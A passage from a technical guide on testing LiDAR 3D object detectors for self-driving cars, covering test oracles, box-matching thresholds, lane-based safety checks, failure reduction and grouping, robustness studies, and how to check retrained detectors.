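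The second test needs realistic recordings, because a wire fence also lets many pulses through and the car should brake for it. In another useful relation, the tester fixes the block to the road and removes it after ten seconds, and the car should then set off again and follow the route of the golden run.

### Worst cases and failure rates

Guided search is good at finding rare failures, but its success rate doesn't measure how often they happen on the road. Tu and colleagues' 80% success rate applies to cars with an object optimised to hide them. A better search would raise the success rate without any change to the detector. Two detectors' success rates are comparable only if the tester gives the search the same budget and permitted changes for both.

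Random tests can estimate a rate, at least for the scans that the fuzzer generates. To apply it to real driving, the tester has to weight each condition by how common it is. Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of driving but half of 100 tests. The detector fails in 20 of the 50 rainy scans and one of the 50 dry ones, which is 21% overall. The estimated rate for real driving is much lower:

0.01 × 20/50 + 0.99 × 1/50 = 0.024, or 2.4%

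This correction requires the tester to choose scans at random within each condition. A guided fuzzer instead chooses each scan based on earlier results and stays near the failures it has found, so the tester can't simply add its tests to the random ones when computing a rate.

A tester can run random tests first to estimate the failure rate, then use a guided search to find failures they missed. Random sampling around each failure the search finds can then show whether it persists under small changes. When Chen and colleagues added small random changes to their hard coupe shapes, average confidence rose only from 0.466 to 0.469. They also moved the hard shapes to other scenes, and confidence was lower than for the original cars at every location. These failures deserve more attention than one that disappears when a single point moves by a centimetre.

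## Deciding whether a test has failed

A fuzzer running overnight produces thousands of output pairs, and a program has to identify the violations. Zhou and Sun's program compared only the number of boxes. A more thorough program matches each source box with a follow-up box and checks how well the two agree, so the tester has to choose several thresholds.

Speth and Pretschner's *GeMTest* is a Python framework for metamorphic tests that decides whether a test has passed in a separate function. One function changes the input, another runs the system under test, and a third compares the outputs and returns pass or fail. They call the comparison a pseudo-oracle because a pass means only that the outputs are potentially correct. GeMTest also stores the data from each test in a database. A tester who keeps the boxes detected in both the original and the changed point clouds can try a new threshold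 without running the detector again.

### Comparing two sets of boxes

The comparison usually takes six steps:

1. Apply the metamorphic relation to the source boxes to get the expected boxes.
2. Discard boxes with a confidence below the cut-off.
3. Discard boxes outside the area that the test covers.
4. Compute the overlap of every expected box with every follow-up box, and pair them up.
5. Check the overlap, label and heading of each pair against the permitted differences.
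6. Count an expected box without a partner as a missed detection, and a follow-up box without a partner as a false detection.

Suppose a change should leave all boxes as they were, and the detector returns the following. The numbers are confidence scores.

| Object | Source output | Follow-up output |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | car, 0.95 | car, 0.94, half a metre to the side (IoU 0.57) |
| Car B | car, 0.52 | car, 0.48, same place |
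| Car C | car, 0.90 | car, 0.90, same place but facing the other way |
| Car D | car, 0.93 | car, 0.92, half a metre further forward (IoU 0.80) |
| Cyclist | cyclist, 0.80 | pedestrian, 0.78, same place |

A strict tester might set the confidence cut-off to 0.5 and require an IoU of 0.7, the same label and a heading within 20 degrees. Only car D then passes. Lowering the required IoU to 0.5 lets car A pass, and a cut-off of 0.4 in the follow-up output lets car B pass. Car C passes if the tester ignores heading, and the cyclist passes if the tester ignores labels. Depending on these choices, the same pair of outputs contains between zero and four failures.

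When a detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, a tester can record the box as a correct detection with the wrong label, or as two errors, a missed cyclist and a false pedestrian (Hoss, 2023, *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*).

The failure count also depends on whether the tester counts objects or tests. Under the strict rules, four objects fail but only one test does. If each object has an independent 1% chance of failing, a test on a frame with ten objects has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, chance of failing. A dataset of busy city streets will therefore produce more failed tests than one of empty roads, even if the detector is equally reliable on both.

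### Greedy and optimal pairing

Greedy pairing links the two closest boxes first, sets them aside and repeats. Optimal pairing chooses the set of links with the smallest total distance, usually with the Hungarian (Munkres) algorithm. According to Hoss, the nuScenes tracking benchmark uses this algorithm and accepts pairs whose centres are up to 2 m apart.

Suppose two pedestrians stand on a pavement at 0 and 1.5 m, and the follow-up boxes are at 0.9 and 3.2 m. Greedy pairing links the second pedestrian to the box at 0.9 m, because they are 0.6 m apart. The first pedestrian is then 3.2 m from the remaining box, which is over the limit, so the program reports one missed and one false detection. Optimal pairing links the pedestrians to the boxes in order, at distances of 0.9 and 1.7 m, so the program reports no failure.

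Neither result is very satisfactory. A pedestrian's box is about 0.6 m wide, so none of these boxes overlap, and a program that uses IoU would report two missed and two false detections.

With a required IoU above 0.5, the choice of matching algorithm rarely matters. More than half of a matched follow-up box then lies inside its expected box, so the follow-up box can't also match a second expected box unless the two expected boxes overlap, and real road users don't occupy the same space. The choice matters mainly for crowds, when the tester uses a low IoU threshold or pairs boxes by the distance between their centres.

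The tester must also decide whether one object may have several partners. Hoss gives the example of a pedestrian whom the detector finds twice. The extra box counts as a false detection only if each object may have just one partner.

### What an overlap threshold measures

Seen from above, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers 8.1 square metres. If its box shifts by a distance d along a side of length a, then:

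IoU = (a − d) / (a + d)

If a box 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long shifts sideways by 0.5 m, its intersection over union (IoU) with the original box is 1.3 / 2.3, or 0.57. If it shifts lengthwise by the same distance, the IoU is 4.0 / 5.0, or 0.80. At a threshold of 0.7, only the sideways shift fails. The box can shift about 32 cm sideways or 79 cm lengthwise before the test fails.

| Difference between the boxes | IoU from above | Result at 0.7 |
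|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m sideways | 0.57 | fails |
| 0.5 m lengthwise | 0.80 | passes |
| turned by 10 degrees | 0.80 | passes |
| 0.5 m too large on every side | 0.53 | fails |

The turned box passes, but the error can still matter. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and the planning software extends its path along the detected heading, a 10-degree error shifts the car's predicted position 3.5 m to the side after two seconds, nearly the width of a lane.

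Height can also change the result. If the box is 1.5 m high and shifts 0.5 m lengthwise and 15 cm upwards, its IoU is still 0.80 from above but only 0.67 in 3D.

The oversized box fails although it covers the whole car. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2022) addresses this with IoGT (intersection over ground truth), which divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone, so the oversized box scores 1. In tests on two datasets, the paper reports that its safety metric identified many unsafe situations compared with standard average precision. An oversized box can still be harmful, because it may extend into the test vehicle's lane and make the vehicle brake.

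Long vehicles cause a different problem. Hoss describes a detector that finds only the rear of a truck. If the truck is 12 m long and the box covers the last 4 m, the IoU is 0.33 and the centres are 4 m apart. Under both common matching rules, this would count as a missed truck and a false detection, although a car driving behind the truck mainly needs the position of the truck's rear.

The IoU formula doesn't include the test vehicle's position. A parked car 60 m away behind a fence fails if its box moves half a metre sideways. But the box of a car waiting in a side road, with its front just short of the test vehicle's lane, can move half a metre forward into the lane and still pass.

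### Seven changes from expert interviews

In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to prioritise failures by how dangerous they are, and to justify their choice of changes in a safety argument that meets industry standards.

In one study, researchers interviewed industry experts about defects and derived seven changes to LiDAR scans from the defects the experts identified. As an example from outside the study, a loose mounting can tilt the sensor, so a matching change would rotate the scan by a degree or two. If an assessor asks why the scan was rotated, the tester can then point to the defect it represents.

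This is a form of defect-based testing. Sahu and Carlan, writing about data quality for machine learning, explain that a good test in this approach could reveal a defect, and that testers first describe potential defects so they can search for such tests.

Interviews are better at finding problems that engineers have already met than ones nobody has noticed yet. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) instead used HAZOP (Hazard and Operability study), a method for systematically asking how each part of a system could deviate from what its designers intended. It produced a structured list of things that can reduce the quality of LiDAR data and connected it to an existing list for cameras. A project for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, combined stakeholder interviews with a literature review to identify how camera, radar and LiDAR sensors degrade. Traceability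 shows why each test exists but not whether the set of tests is complete, so a tester could compare the seven changes with such lists to find gaps.

### Checking the test vehicle's lane

Speth and colleagues call their oracles egocentric because they judge each box relative to the test vehicle, or "ego vehicle". The oracles check whether a road user's box has shifted into or out of the lane where the test vehicle is expected to drive. If L is the area of that lane, b the expected box and b′ its partner in the follow-up output, a simple way to write them is:

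Shift out of lane: b overlaps L, and b′ does not

Shift into lane: b does not overlap L, and b′ does

An error that shifts an object's detected position out of the lane is dangerous because the test vehicle may treat a blocked path as clear, while a shift into the lane may make it brake or swerve for no reason.

Suppose the lane is 3.6 m wide and the other cars measure 4.5 by 1.8 m, as before:

| Car | Shift of its box | IoU | Overlap test at 0.7 | Lane test |
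|---|---|---|---|---|
| parked 6 m to the left | 0.5 m sideways | 0.57 | fails | passes |
| straight ahead, in mid-lane | 0.5 m sideways | 0.57 | fails | passes |
| parked with 20 cm inside the lane | 0.3 m sideways, away from the lane | 0.71 | passes | fails (out) |
| waiting in a side road, 30 cm short of the lane | 0.5 m forward | 0.80 | passes | fails (into) |

Both tests would pass a lengthwise shift of 0.5 m in mid-lane. The lane test also catches errors that the overlap test accepts, so its failures are not just a subset of the overlap failures. The results would change again if a car counted as in the lane only when its centre was inside, because the parked car that sticks out into the lane by 20 cm would then never count.

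Speth and colleagues ran half a million tests on five LiDAR detectors and two datasets. About 48,000 tests (9.6%) failed under oracles based on IoU, compared with 342 (0.07%) under the "shift out of ego lane" oracle. They conclude that testers can analyse each of the 342 failures by hand within budget.

Lane failures are less useful than overlap failures for comparing detectors because there are fewer of them. If the tests were spread evenly, each combination of detector and change would have about 14,000 tests, with about 1,370 overlap failures and ten lane failures. Even if failures are independent, a count of ten has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 18, so if one detector failed 20 times and another ten, the difference could still be chance. The overlap failures would reveal much smaller differences, although many of those failures may not matter for safety.

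### What the lane test can miss

A test that only checks for boxes lost from the lane will pass even if the detector loses a pedestrian on the pavement who is about to step into the lane. Someone a metre from the lane, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, reaches it in 0.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 10 m in that time. Hoss raises the same concern about areas that a tester excludes, since a pedestrian outside the tested area may be running towards the junction.

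To catch such cases, the tester can widen the lane by the distance a road user could cover in the time the test vehicle needs to react. Allowing two seconds for a walking pedestrian adds 2.8 m on each side. The test will then count some harmless failures again, so the margin should depend on the type of road user. The test still checks only positions. Pham and colleagues found that errors in detected positions carry over into predicted paths, so a box that stays outside the lane can still cause the software to predict the wrong movement.

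Checking only whether a box is in the lane also misses position errors along the lane. If the box of the car ahead moves 2 m further away, its IoU falls to 0.38, but the test still passes because the box is still in the lane. The test vehicle may then brake too late. Limiting the allowed change in distance to the nearest object in the lane would catch this error.

A box that disappears has no new position, so the tester should count it as having left the lane. Otherwise, a detector could stop detecting the car ahead and still pass the test.

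False boxes need a similar rule. If the follow-up output contains a non-existent pedestrian in the middle of the lane, no existing box has shifted into or out of the lane, but the test vehicle may brake hard and be hit from behind. The tester should therefore also count every box in the lane that has no match in the source output. The 342 failures include only shifts out of the lane, so they provide little evidence about unnecessary braking.

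The test also depends on knowing where the lane is. If the tester assumes the lane is straight but the road bends with a radius of 200 m, the assumed lane is off by d²/(2 × 200) metres at a distance of d metres. The error is 1 m at 20 m and more than 6 m at 50 m, where the test checks the wrong part of the street. For a recorded drive, the tester can instead use the path the car took over the next few seconds.

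The edge of the lane is also a threshold. If a box extends 2 cm into the lane and moves 3 cm away, it has left the lane, although the change is unimportant. A tester can avoid this by requiring that the box initially extends at least 20 cm into the lane.

### Judging an error by how the car would drive

Several researchers try to measure danger more generally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, argue that detectors should prioritise the objects most likely to interfere with what the vehicle is doing. A score based on this idea can rank a pedestrian at the kerb above a parked car 60 m away without setting a cutoff between them.

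A tester can also check directly whether a detection error changes how the car drives. *MoDitector* (2025) describes rerunning simulated drives that ended in a safety violation, with the simulator's true boxes replacing the detector's output from the first perception error onward. If the violation no longer occurs, the perception error was evidently necessary for it. This is strong evidence, but it requires a simulator in which the car and the traffic can react. With a recorded scan, the tester can only compare the plans the software makes from the source and follow-up boxes.

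The result then depends on the planning software. A cautious planner might brake in both cases, so the error would not show, while another would drive on. Hoss cites Schreier and others, who warn against relying only on planner-based measures because counts of correct, false and missed detections still predicted driving performance best. Safety measures also need testing, and Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi compare two of them in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* to find out to what extent they measure safety.

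*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* describes a similar difficulty with metamorphic relations, which rarely capture all safety-critical behaviour when traffic, weather and other road users keep changing. It adds that relations can be useful for testing without being complete or perfect, which is also true of the lane test.

### Reading 48,000 failures

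If a person needs two minutes to review each failure, 48,000 failures take 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. The 342 lane failures take less than 12 hours. At the same rate, the 181,547 inconsistencies that MetaLiDAR found would take about three years. A team that tries to review every failure will probably get through only a small share of them, so a filter is worthwhile.

After reading the lane failures, the tester should still read a random sample of the others. Reading 500 takes about 17 hours, and if none is dangerous, the share of dangerous failures is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%. But that limit allows almost 290 dangerous failures among the nearly 48,000, close to the number that the lane test found. Reading 3,000 would take 100 hours and lower the limit to about 48 if none were dangerous.

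A sample is especially useful when it contains something dangerous. If the tester finds several pedestrians at the kerb that the detector lost, the lane is too narrow, and widening it will catch the others automatically. If the tester has stored both sets of boxes, recomputing the verdicts for all half a million tests should take minutes.

### What a test report has to state

Hoss's checklist covers everything that affects whether a detection counts as correct, false or missed. He applies it to the nuScenes tracking benchmark, among others. The table shows his description next to an example of what a metamorphic test could specify.

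| Item | nuScenes tracking benchmark | Example for a metamorphic test |
|---|---|---|
| Tested area | up to 40 to 50 m, depending on the class | up to 50 m, with lane failures listed separately |
| Excluded objects | bicycles in racks, some classes, objects without any LiDAR or radar point | objects with fewer than ten points left after the change |
| Confidence | results averaged over 40 cut-offs | at least 0.6 in the source and 0.4 in the follow-up |
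| Distance between boxes | between centres on the ground, threshold 2 m | IoU from above, at least 0.5 |
| Label | must be the same | a different label counts as one classification error |
| Heading | not part of the matching rule | within 20 degrees |
| Pairing | one to one, Munkres' algorithm | one to one, Munkres' algorithm |
| Border cases | none specified | a box up to 20 cm outside the area still counts |
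| Missed frames | each one counts as a missed detection | each frame is a separate test |

Testers can easily forget border cases. Hoss describes a pedestrian whose true position is just inside the tested area while the detector's box is just outside. The pedestrian counts as missed if the program discards boxes outside the area before pairing detections with real objects, but as correctly detected if it pairs them first.

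Hoss asks for the reference sensor's field of view, the labelling rules and the time difference between the two systems. These checklist items are simpler in a metamorphic test, which compares two outputs from the same detector, both based on the same recorded frame. But the report has to state other details, including the exact change and its strength, the formula for the expected boxes, and how often the detector's output varies when the scan stays the same. It should also give the number of tests and objects, and how many the program skipped as invalid, so that readers know what the failure rate is a share of.

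Publications can easily omit these details. Hoss also applied the checklist to his own earlier test, which used drone footage of a junction to check a LiDAR sensor on the pavement. The original publication didn't mention that the test used no confidence cut-off, that several detected tracks could match the same car, or that it left out moments when something hid the car. He concedes that even his completed checklist leaves some details unclear. Testers can resolve most of these by publishing the comparison program and both sets of boxes.

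## Finding the cause of a wrong detection and checking the repair

Even after filtering, a tester may have hundreds of violations, and many probably share a cause. If stray points next to a pedestrian can make a detector miss that pedestrian, a fuzzer will find the same fault in scans of dozens of streets. To find the causes, the tester can reduce each change to the part that triggers the failure, sort the failures into groups and run the same scans through a second detector.

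### Reducing a failing change

Suppose ten points added beside the road make a pedestrian's bounding box disappear. Delta debugging, an automatic method for shrinking a failing input, can find which of the ten are needed to cause this failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes the procedure. The algorithm splits the input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input without that part. Whenever a smaller version still fails, the algorithm continues from there. If no smaller version fails, it splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

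The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest possible set of points. It may end with two points that hide the pedestrian only when both are present, even though a point it discarded earlier would have hidden the pedestrian by itself.

For n elements, the algorithm needs up to n² + 3n runs, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022). With 1,000 added points, that is about a million runs, or four and a half hours at 62 frames a second. If the tester first groups the points into 50 clusters of neighbours, the worst case is 2,650 runs, or 43 seconds. The tester can then split up only the clusters that contribute to the wrong detection.

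Inserting a van adds its points to the scan and removes the points behind it, so the tester can apply each half of the edit separately. If the detector loses a cyclist next to the van's position when only the background points are removed, the van's shape is not the cause. No sensor could record such a half-edited scan, so a wrong detection on it helps with diagnosis but doesn't itself count as a failure.

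When the strength of a change can be adjusted, as with noise, the tester can search for the weakest setting that still makes the detector fail. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) does this for a robot's object detector. It also checks changes too weak to cause an outright failure, because the detector may still find a screw but shift its bounding box considerably.

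Reduction becomes unreliable if the detector's output varies between runs. Suppose a failure appears in 70% of runs and the reduction takes ten correct steps. With one run per step, the chance of seeing the failure at every step is 0.7¹⁰, or 3%. Five runs per step raise the chance of seeing it at least once at every step to 98%. The tester also has to know how often the failure occurs on the unchanged scan, or the algorithm may shrink the change to something irrelevant. Valle and colleagues tested versions of delta debugging that use repeated runs on an elevator system and a mobile robot. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

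### Grouping the failures

For every failure, the tester can record the kind of error, the object's class and distance, the number of points left on it, and the detector's confidence in its box before the change. The tester can then group the results by these properties and compare the share of tested objects that failed in each group, rather than the number of failures. Neighbouring frames of the same parked car should count as one case.

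The effects of distance and point count are hard to separate because distant objects have fewer points. Comparing objects that have the same number of points but are at different distances can help separate them. With more factors, a tester needs statistics. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) uses rank correlation and other measures to relate errors on pedestrians to properties of the object and scene. In that study, distance had more influence on false detections of pedestrians in camera-based detectors than in LiDAR-based ones.

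False detections have several causes too. *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) sorts them by overlap with the labelled objects. A false detection is a localisation error if its IoU with an object of the right class is between 0.1 and 0.4. Otherwise, it is a confusion between classes if its IoU with an object of another class is at least 0.1, and a confusion with the background if not.

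In *From Points to Parts* (2019), most high-scoring false car detections on KITTI came from the background or from poor localisation. The background group included unlabelled objects, so some of these boxes may have been on real cars. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) also found that a large part of the pedestrian and cyclist errors made by PV-RCNN, a LiDAR detector, came from the background. It attributes this to points having no colour, which makes it easy for a detector to mistake an object of similar shape for a person.

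### Trying a second detector

A tester can run the failing scans on a detector of a different design to see whether it fails too. If PointPillars misses a pedestrian and PointRCNN finds them, the scan evidently contains enough information, and the fault lies in PointPillars or its training. If both miss the pedestrian, the scan may be unrealistic, the pedestrian may have too few points, or the two detectors may share a weakness. The second detector's miss is evidence about the effect of the change only if that detector found the pedestrian in the source scan.

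The comparison is less fair when the scans come from a guided search, because the search adapts them to the first detector. Sun and colleagues tested PointPillars and PointRCNN on 20 sets of points that an optimiser had tuned until Apollo 5.0 reported a false car, and neither detector reported a false car on any of them.

Disagreements between detectors can also be grouped. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records whether a camera detector and a LiDAR detector disagree about each object, and uses the object's attributes to explain the disagreements. The same approach would work with two LiDAR detectors.

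### Which points a box depends on

Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, developed a way to measure how much each point contributes to a box. They divide the scan into 20 cm voxels, delete most of them at random and run the detector on what remains. They repeat this 3,000 times with different voxels. Each time, they compute a similarity S between the original box and the best new one, which falls with a lower confidence or a different position, size or heading. S is 0 if no box with the same label overlaps the original. Then:

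importance of a point = average S over the runs that kept the point

The method needs no access to the detector's internals and takes about 50 seconds per KITTI frame with PointPillars.

The resulting maps explain some false detections. PointPillars misclassified a rubbish container as a car, apparently because its upper rear edge resembled a roof rail. It also misclassified a trailer as a car, and the points that mattered most to that detection were on the licence plate, which reflects strongly. A tester can check such an explanation by lowering the intensity of the plate's points and running the detector again.

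Licence plates mattered less to the detector SECOND than to PointPillars. When Schinagl and colleagues trained PointPillars without intensity data, it relied more on the edges of cars, as SECOND does. For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most to all the detectors they compared.

### Points that affect boxes elsewhere

Zhou and Sun showed that stray points beside the road can make a detector lose a box on the road. The detector's grid cells are one possible cause, and sampling is another. *SEIP* (2023), a study of roadside LiDARs, explains that PointPillars makes every pillar's data the same size by randomly sampling points from pillars that have too many and padding the rest with zeros. If a pillar has room for 32 points and already holds 32 from a pedestrian, adding 16 points of spray means that, on average, only about 21 of the pedestrian's points reach the network.

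Detectors also use the surroundings of an object. After Schinagl and colleagues removed every point inside the boxes, PointPillars still reported some of the objects. The maps show that it relied on the distinctive gaps that cars leave in the points on the ground. In a deletion test, removing a car without filling its gap may therefore leave the detector good evidence that the car is still there.

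Some detectors use attention, a mechanism that lets a network combine information from distant parts of the scan. In these detectors, changed points may affect detections farther away. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that attention spreads noise from distant points to real objects in the detector FocalFormer3D. They infer this from the many objects it missed and don't test it separately. A tester could test it by changing only points more than 20 m from an object and measuring how often the object's box disappears.

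### Sparse and distant objects

A detector has little room for error when an object has few points. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) examined what a very accurate offline detector misses. The detector completely missed some 5,100 of about a million labelled vehicles. Half of the missed vehicles had fewer than five points, and 90% had fewer than 24.

Boxes also become less accurate with distance. In *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images Using Labeled Data* (2019), the typical heading error for a reference car rose from 2.3 to 7.3 and then 16.4 degrees at three increasing distances. The error along the line of sight rose from 0.41 to 0.67 m. The paper suggests that the training data contained too few distant objects, which would be easier to fix than a lack of points.

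Such objects are often borderline cases, so before blaming a particular change, the tester should check whether random noise of similar size also makes the detector miss them.

### Cars with too few points

A car 6 m away normally has about 2,000 points. It can have far fewer if something hides most of it, but then the scan also contains the obstacle. Sun and colleagues tested whether detectors take this into account. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI scans and moved each set to an open space 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN detected a car in every case, mostly with nearly the same confidence as before. The result was the same for 100 cars originally more than 30 m away. All three detected a car from one set of only 38 points.

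Together with the empty boxes in *OccAM's Laser*, this suggests that a detector may treat a shadow as evidence for a car without requiring a shadow to detect one. As Sun and colleagues trained PointPillars and PointRCNN, the detectors' AP rose, but they also accepted a larger share of the sparse false cars.

Rejecting every nearby object with few points would be dangerous. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* shows two cars side by side in rain, a white one with a normal number of points and a black one with almost none. The other laser beams aimed at the supposed car give a better clue. There is no solid car if they pass through and hit the road behind it, but there may be a dark one if they return nothing.

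Later work has often added such checks beside the detector. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) checks whether a detected object casts a plausible shadow. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes checking for shadows that have no detected object, and checking whether objects move plausibly from frame to frame. According to the survey, false points can still fool industry-grade detectors in more than 35% of attempts, even with newer sensors that randomise the timing of their pulses. A tester therefore can't assume that a newer detector has learned the rule, and should repeat the experiment on the detector being tested.

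### Six detectors at increasing levels of change

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, wanted to know how much change a detector can take before it fails. They tested six detectors on KITTI's validation scans. For each object that a detector found, they changed 25% or 50% of the points in its box:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | move random points in random directions, by up to 1% of the box's diagonal |
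| 2 | move random points towards the centre of the box |
| 3 | move the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | add points at random places in the box, or remove random points |
| 5 | add points near the edges of the box, or remove the outermost points |

The detectors had the following AP on unchanged scans. The last column is the mean over the three classes (mAP).

| Detector | Works on | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | mAP |
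|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-A² | grid | 85.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| PV-RCNN | points and grid | 86.3 | 55.7 | 75.2 | 72.4 |
| VoxSeT | grid | 84.0 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| PointRCNN | points | 82.7 | 55.3 | 75.6 | 71.2 |
| SECOND | grid | 83.6 | 51.1 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| PointPillars | grid | 80.4 | 51.9 | 67.7 | 66.7 |

Level 1 had no significant effect. With half the points changed, mAP fell to around 75% of its original value at level 2 and to less than half at level 5. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the largest share of their mAP, but Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found no clear link between a detector's type and its robustness. Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class.

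Points can move much farther at level 2 than at level 1, so the drop between the two levels doesn't show that direction matters more than distance. On a car 4 m long, a point can move about 5 cm at level 1, while a point at the rear can move up to 2 m at level 2, because only the centre of the box limits the shift. With 25% of the points changed, several detectors did better at level 5 than at level 4, so the levels aren't a strict scale of difficulty.

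Adding points reduced mAP more than removing them at level 4, but removing points usually reduced it more at level 5. Randomly removed points may be redundant, while removing the outermost ones destroys the object's outline.

In another test at level 3, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari enlarged the area of change around each object, and mAP fell for all six detectors. They attribute the drop to lost context, but the larger area also let points move further, so the test can't separate the two effects.

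The study also reports the share of objects missed, but those figures need caution. It says 81% to 85% of pedestrians were missed on unchanged scans. AP can't exceed the share of objects with a correct box, so a pedestrian AP of 51 to 60 is hard to reconcile with so many misses, even if the two figures cover somewhat different pedestrians.

### Do newer detectors do better?

Chandorkar and colleagues compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D on nuScenes and Waymo. They changed the scans using five methods. Four use the detector's internals to find harmful changes, and the fifth, LiDAttack, uses only the detector's outputs. The table shows the percentage of AP lost on nuScenes, first for cars and then for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together.

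| Change | PointPillars (older, pillars) | PillarNeSt (newer, pillars) | CenterPoint (older, voxels) | FocalFormer3D (newer, voxels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP on unchanged scans | 35.9 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 70.5 |
| Add points | 85.4 / 36.5 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 7.8 / 31.8 |
| Shift points | 10.0 / 23.9 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 |
| Remove points | 25.9 / 17.7 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 20.6 / 34.8 |
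| Disrupt internal features | 8.6 / 26.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 16.6 / 41.9 | 17.5 / 30.1 |
| LiDAttack | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 | −0.1 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 2.6 |

Newer detectors are more accurate but not consistently more robust. The newer detector of each pair lost a larger share of its AP in 9 of 16 comparisons, excluding those with LiDAttack, which had little effect. The type of grid made a clearer difference. Shifted points did far more damage to the voxel-based detectors than to the pillar-based ones. On Waymo, CenterPoint lost 91.0% of its AP for cars and FocalFormer3D lost 88.5%, compared with 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars. Added points did more damage to the pillar-based detectors.

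Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that pillar-based detectors are more robust overall, but this depends on which changes they tested. They included at least one method that they expected to work well against each detector, so the pattern is partly a result of that choice. As in the corruption benchmarks, measuring relative loss also makes weak detectors look more robust, and PillarNeSt has nearly twice the mAP of PointPillars before any changes.

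Beyond AP, the study breaks the failures down in five ways:

- **Misclassification and confidence.** A test counted as a failure if the detector gave the object a wrong label or a confidence below 0.15, and objects missed in the original scan didn't count. Most new errors were missed objects. Raising the limit to 0.25 increased the average failure rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points, so few failures depended on the exact limit.
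- **Localisation error.** Heading suffered more than position or size. When points were missing, FocalFormer3D still found many objects but turned their boxes badly. These errors cover only objects that the detector still found, so a detector that loses all the difficult ones can look precise.
- **Distance.** Objects within 20 m were usually more robust than those at 35 to 50 m. Shifted points and disrupted features were the exceptions, with similar failure rates at all distances.
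- **Point density.** More points on an object usually helped, but made no difference to the voxel-based detectors when points shifted or to PointPillars when points were added.
- **Point location.** Chandorkar and colleagues shrank each box to 80% of its size, which left about half the points inside. Changes to inner and outer points were mostly similarly harmful, but removing inner points did more damage than removing outer ones.

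The last result seems to contradict *Hi-ALPS*, where removing the outermost points was especially harmful, but the two studies define "outer" differently. In *Hi-ALPS*, it means the points furthest from the centre, which on a car are mostly at its ends. Chandorkar and colleagues count any point near a face of the box as outer, including one in the middle of a door.

### Retraining on failing scans

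The usual repair is to add failing scans, labeled with the correct boxes, to the training set. LiRTest, MultiTest and SORBET all reported gains from this, but a gain alone doesn't show that the repair removed the cause of the wrong detections.

Repairing one fault can cause another. *BEVDetNet* (2021) reports that training on more objects with few points, the main source of missed detections, led to more false detections. Sun and colleagues added sparse false cars to the training scans so that detectors would learn to ignore them. PointPillars then accepted 70.1% of new false cars, down from 83.6%, and PointRCNN accepted 79.7%, down from 88.3%. But both detectors lost more than 10% of their performance on KITTI's hardest category, which includes heavily hidden cars, apparently because they had also become less likely to detect real cars with few points.

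A wrong detection can sometimes be repaired without retraining, by correcting a wrong setting or by filtering out isolated points before the detector runs, although the filter may also remove real points on a distant pedestrian. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari propose using a separate confidence cut-off for each class and adding more pedestrians and cyclists to the training data, but they tested neither.

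### A fair check of the repair

Before retraining, the tester should set aside four kinds of test data:

1. **New seeds.** These should come from other drives.
2. **New operators.** If the training scans contain one fog simulator's output, the test should include another's. A repair for missing points should also face occlusion by real objects.
3. **Recorded bad weather.** Hahner and colleagues did this when they trained on simulated fog and tested on recorded fog. Recordings of rain should include dark cars.
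4. **Unchanged scans.** The tester should report missed and false detections for each class, since a gain for cars can hide a loss for pedestrians.

The comparison also needs a second detector, retrained for the same time with the same number of additional scans, all of them ordinary. Otherwise the gain may come from extra training. Several training runs of each version are better than one, because results can vary. In *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection*, the AP of a camera-based detector still fluctuated late in training. If a guided search found the original failures, the tester should run a new search with the same budget against the retrained detector.

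The following example is invented. A developer retrains a detector on scans with simulated fog, then counts the missed objects among 1,000 in each test:

| Test | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Same fog simulator, same drives | 200 | 80 |
| Same fog simulator, new drives | 200 | 130 |
| Different fog simulator, new drives | 180 | 176 |
| Recorded fog | 220 | 223 |
| Unchanged scans, new drives | 60 | 72 |

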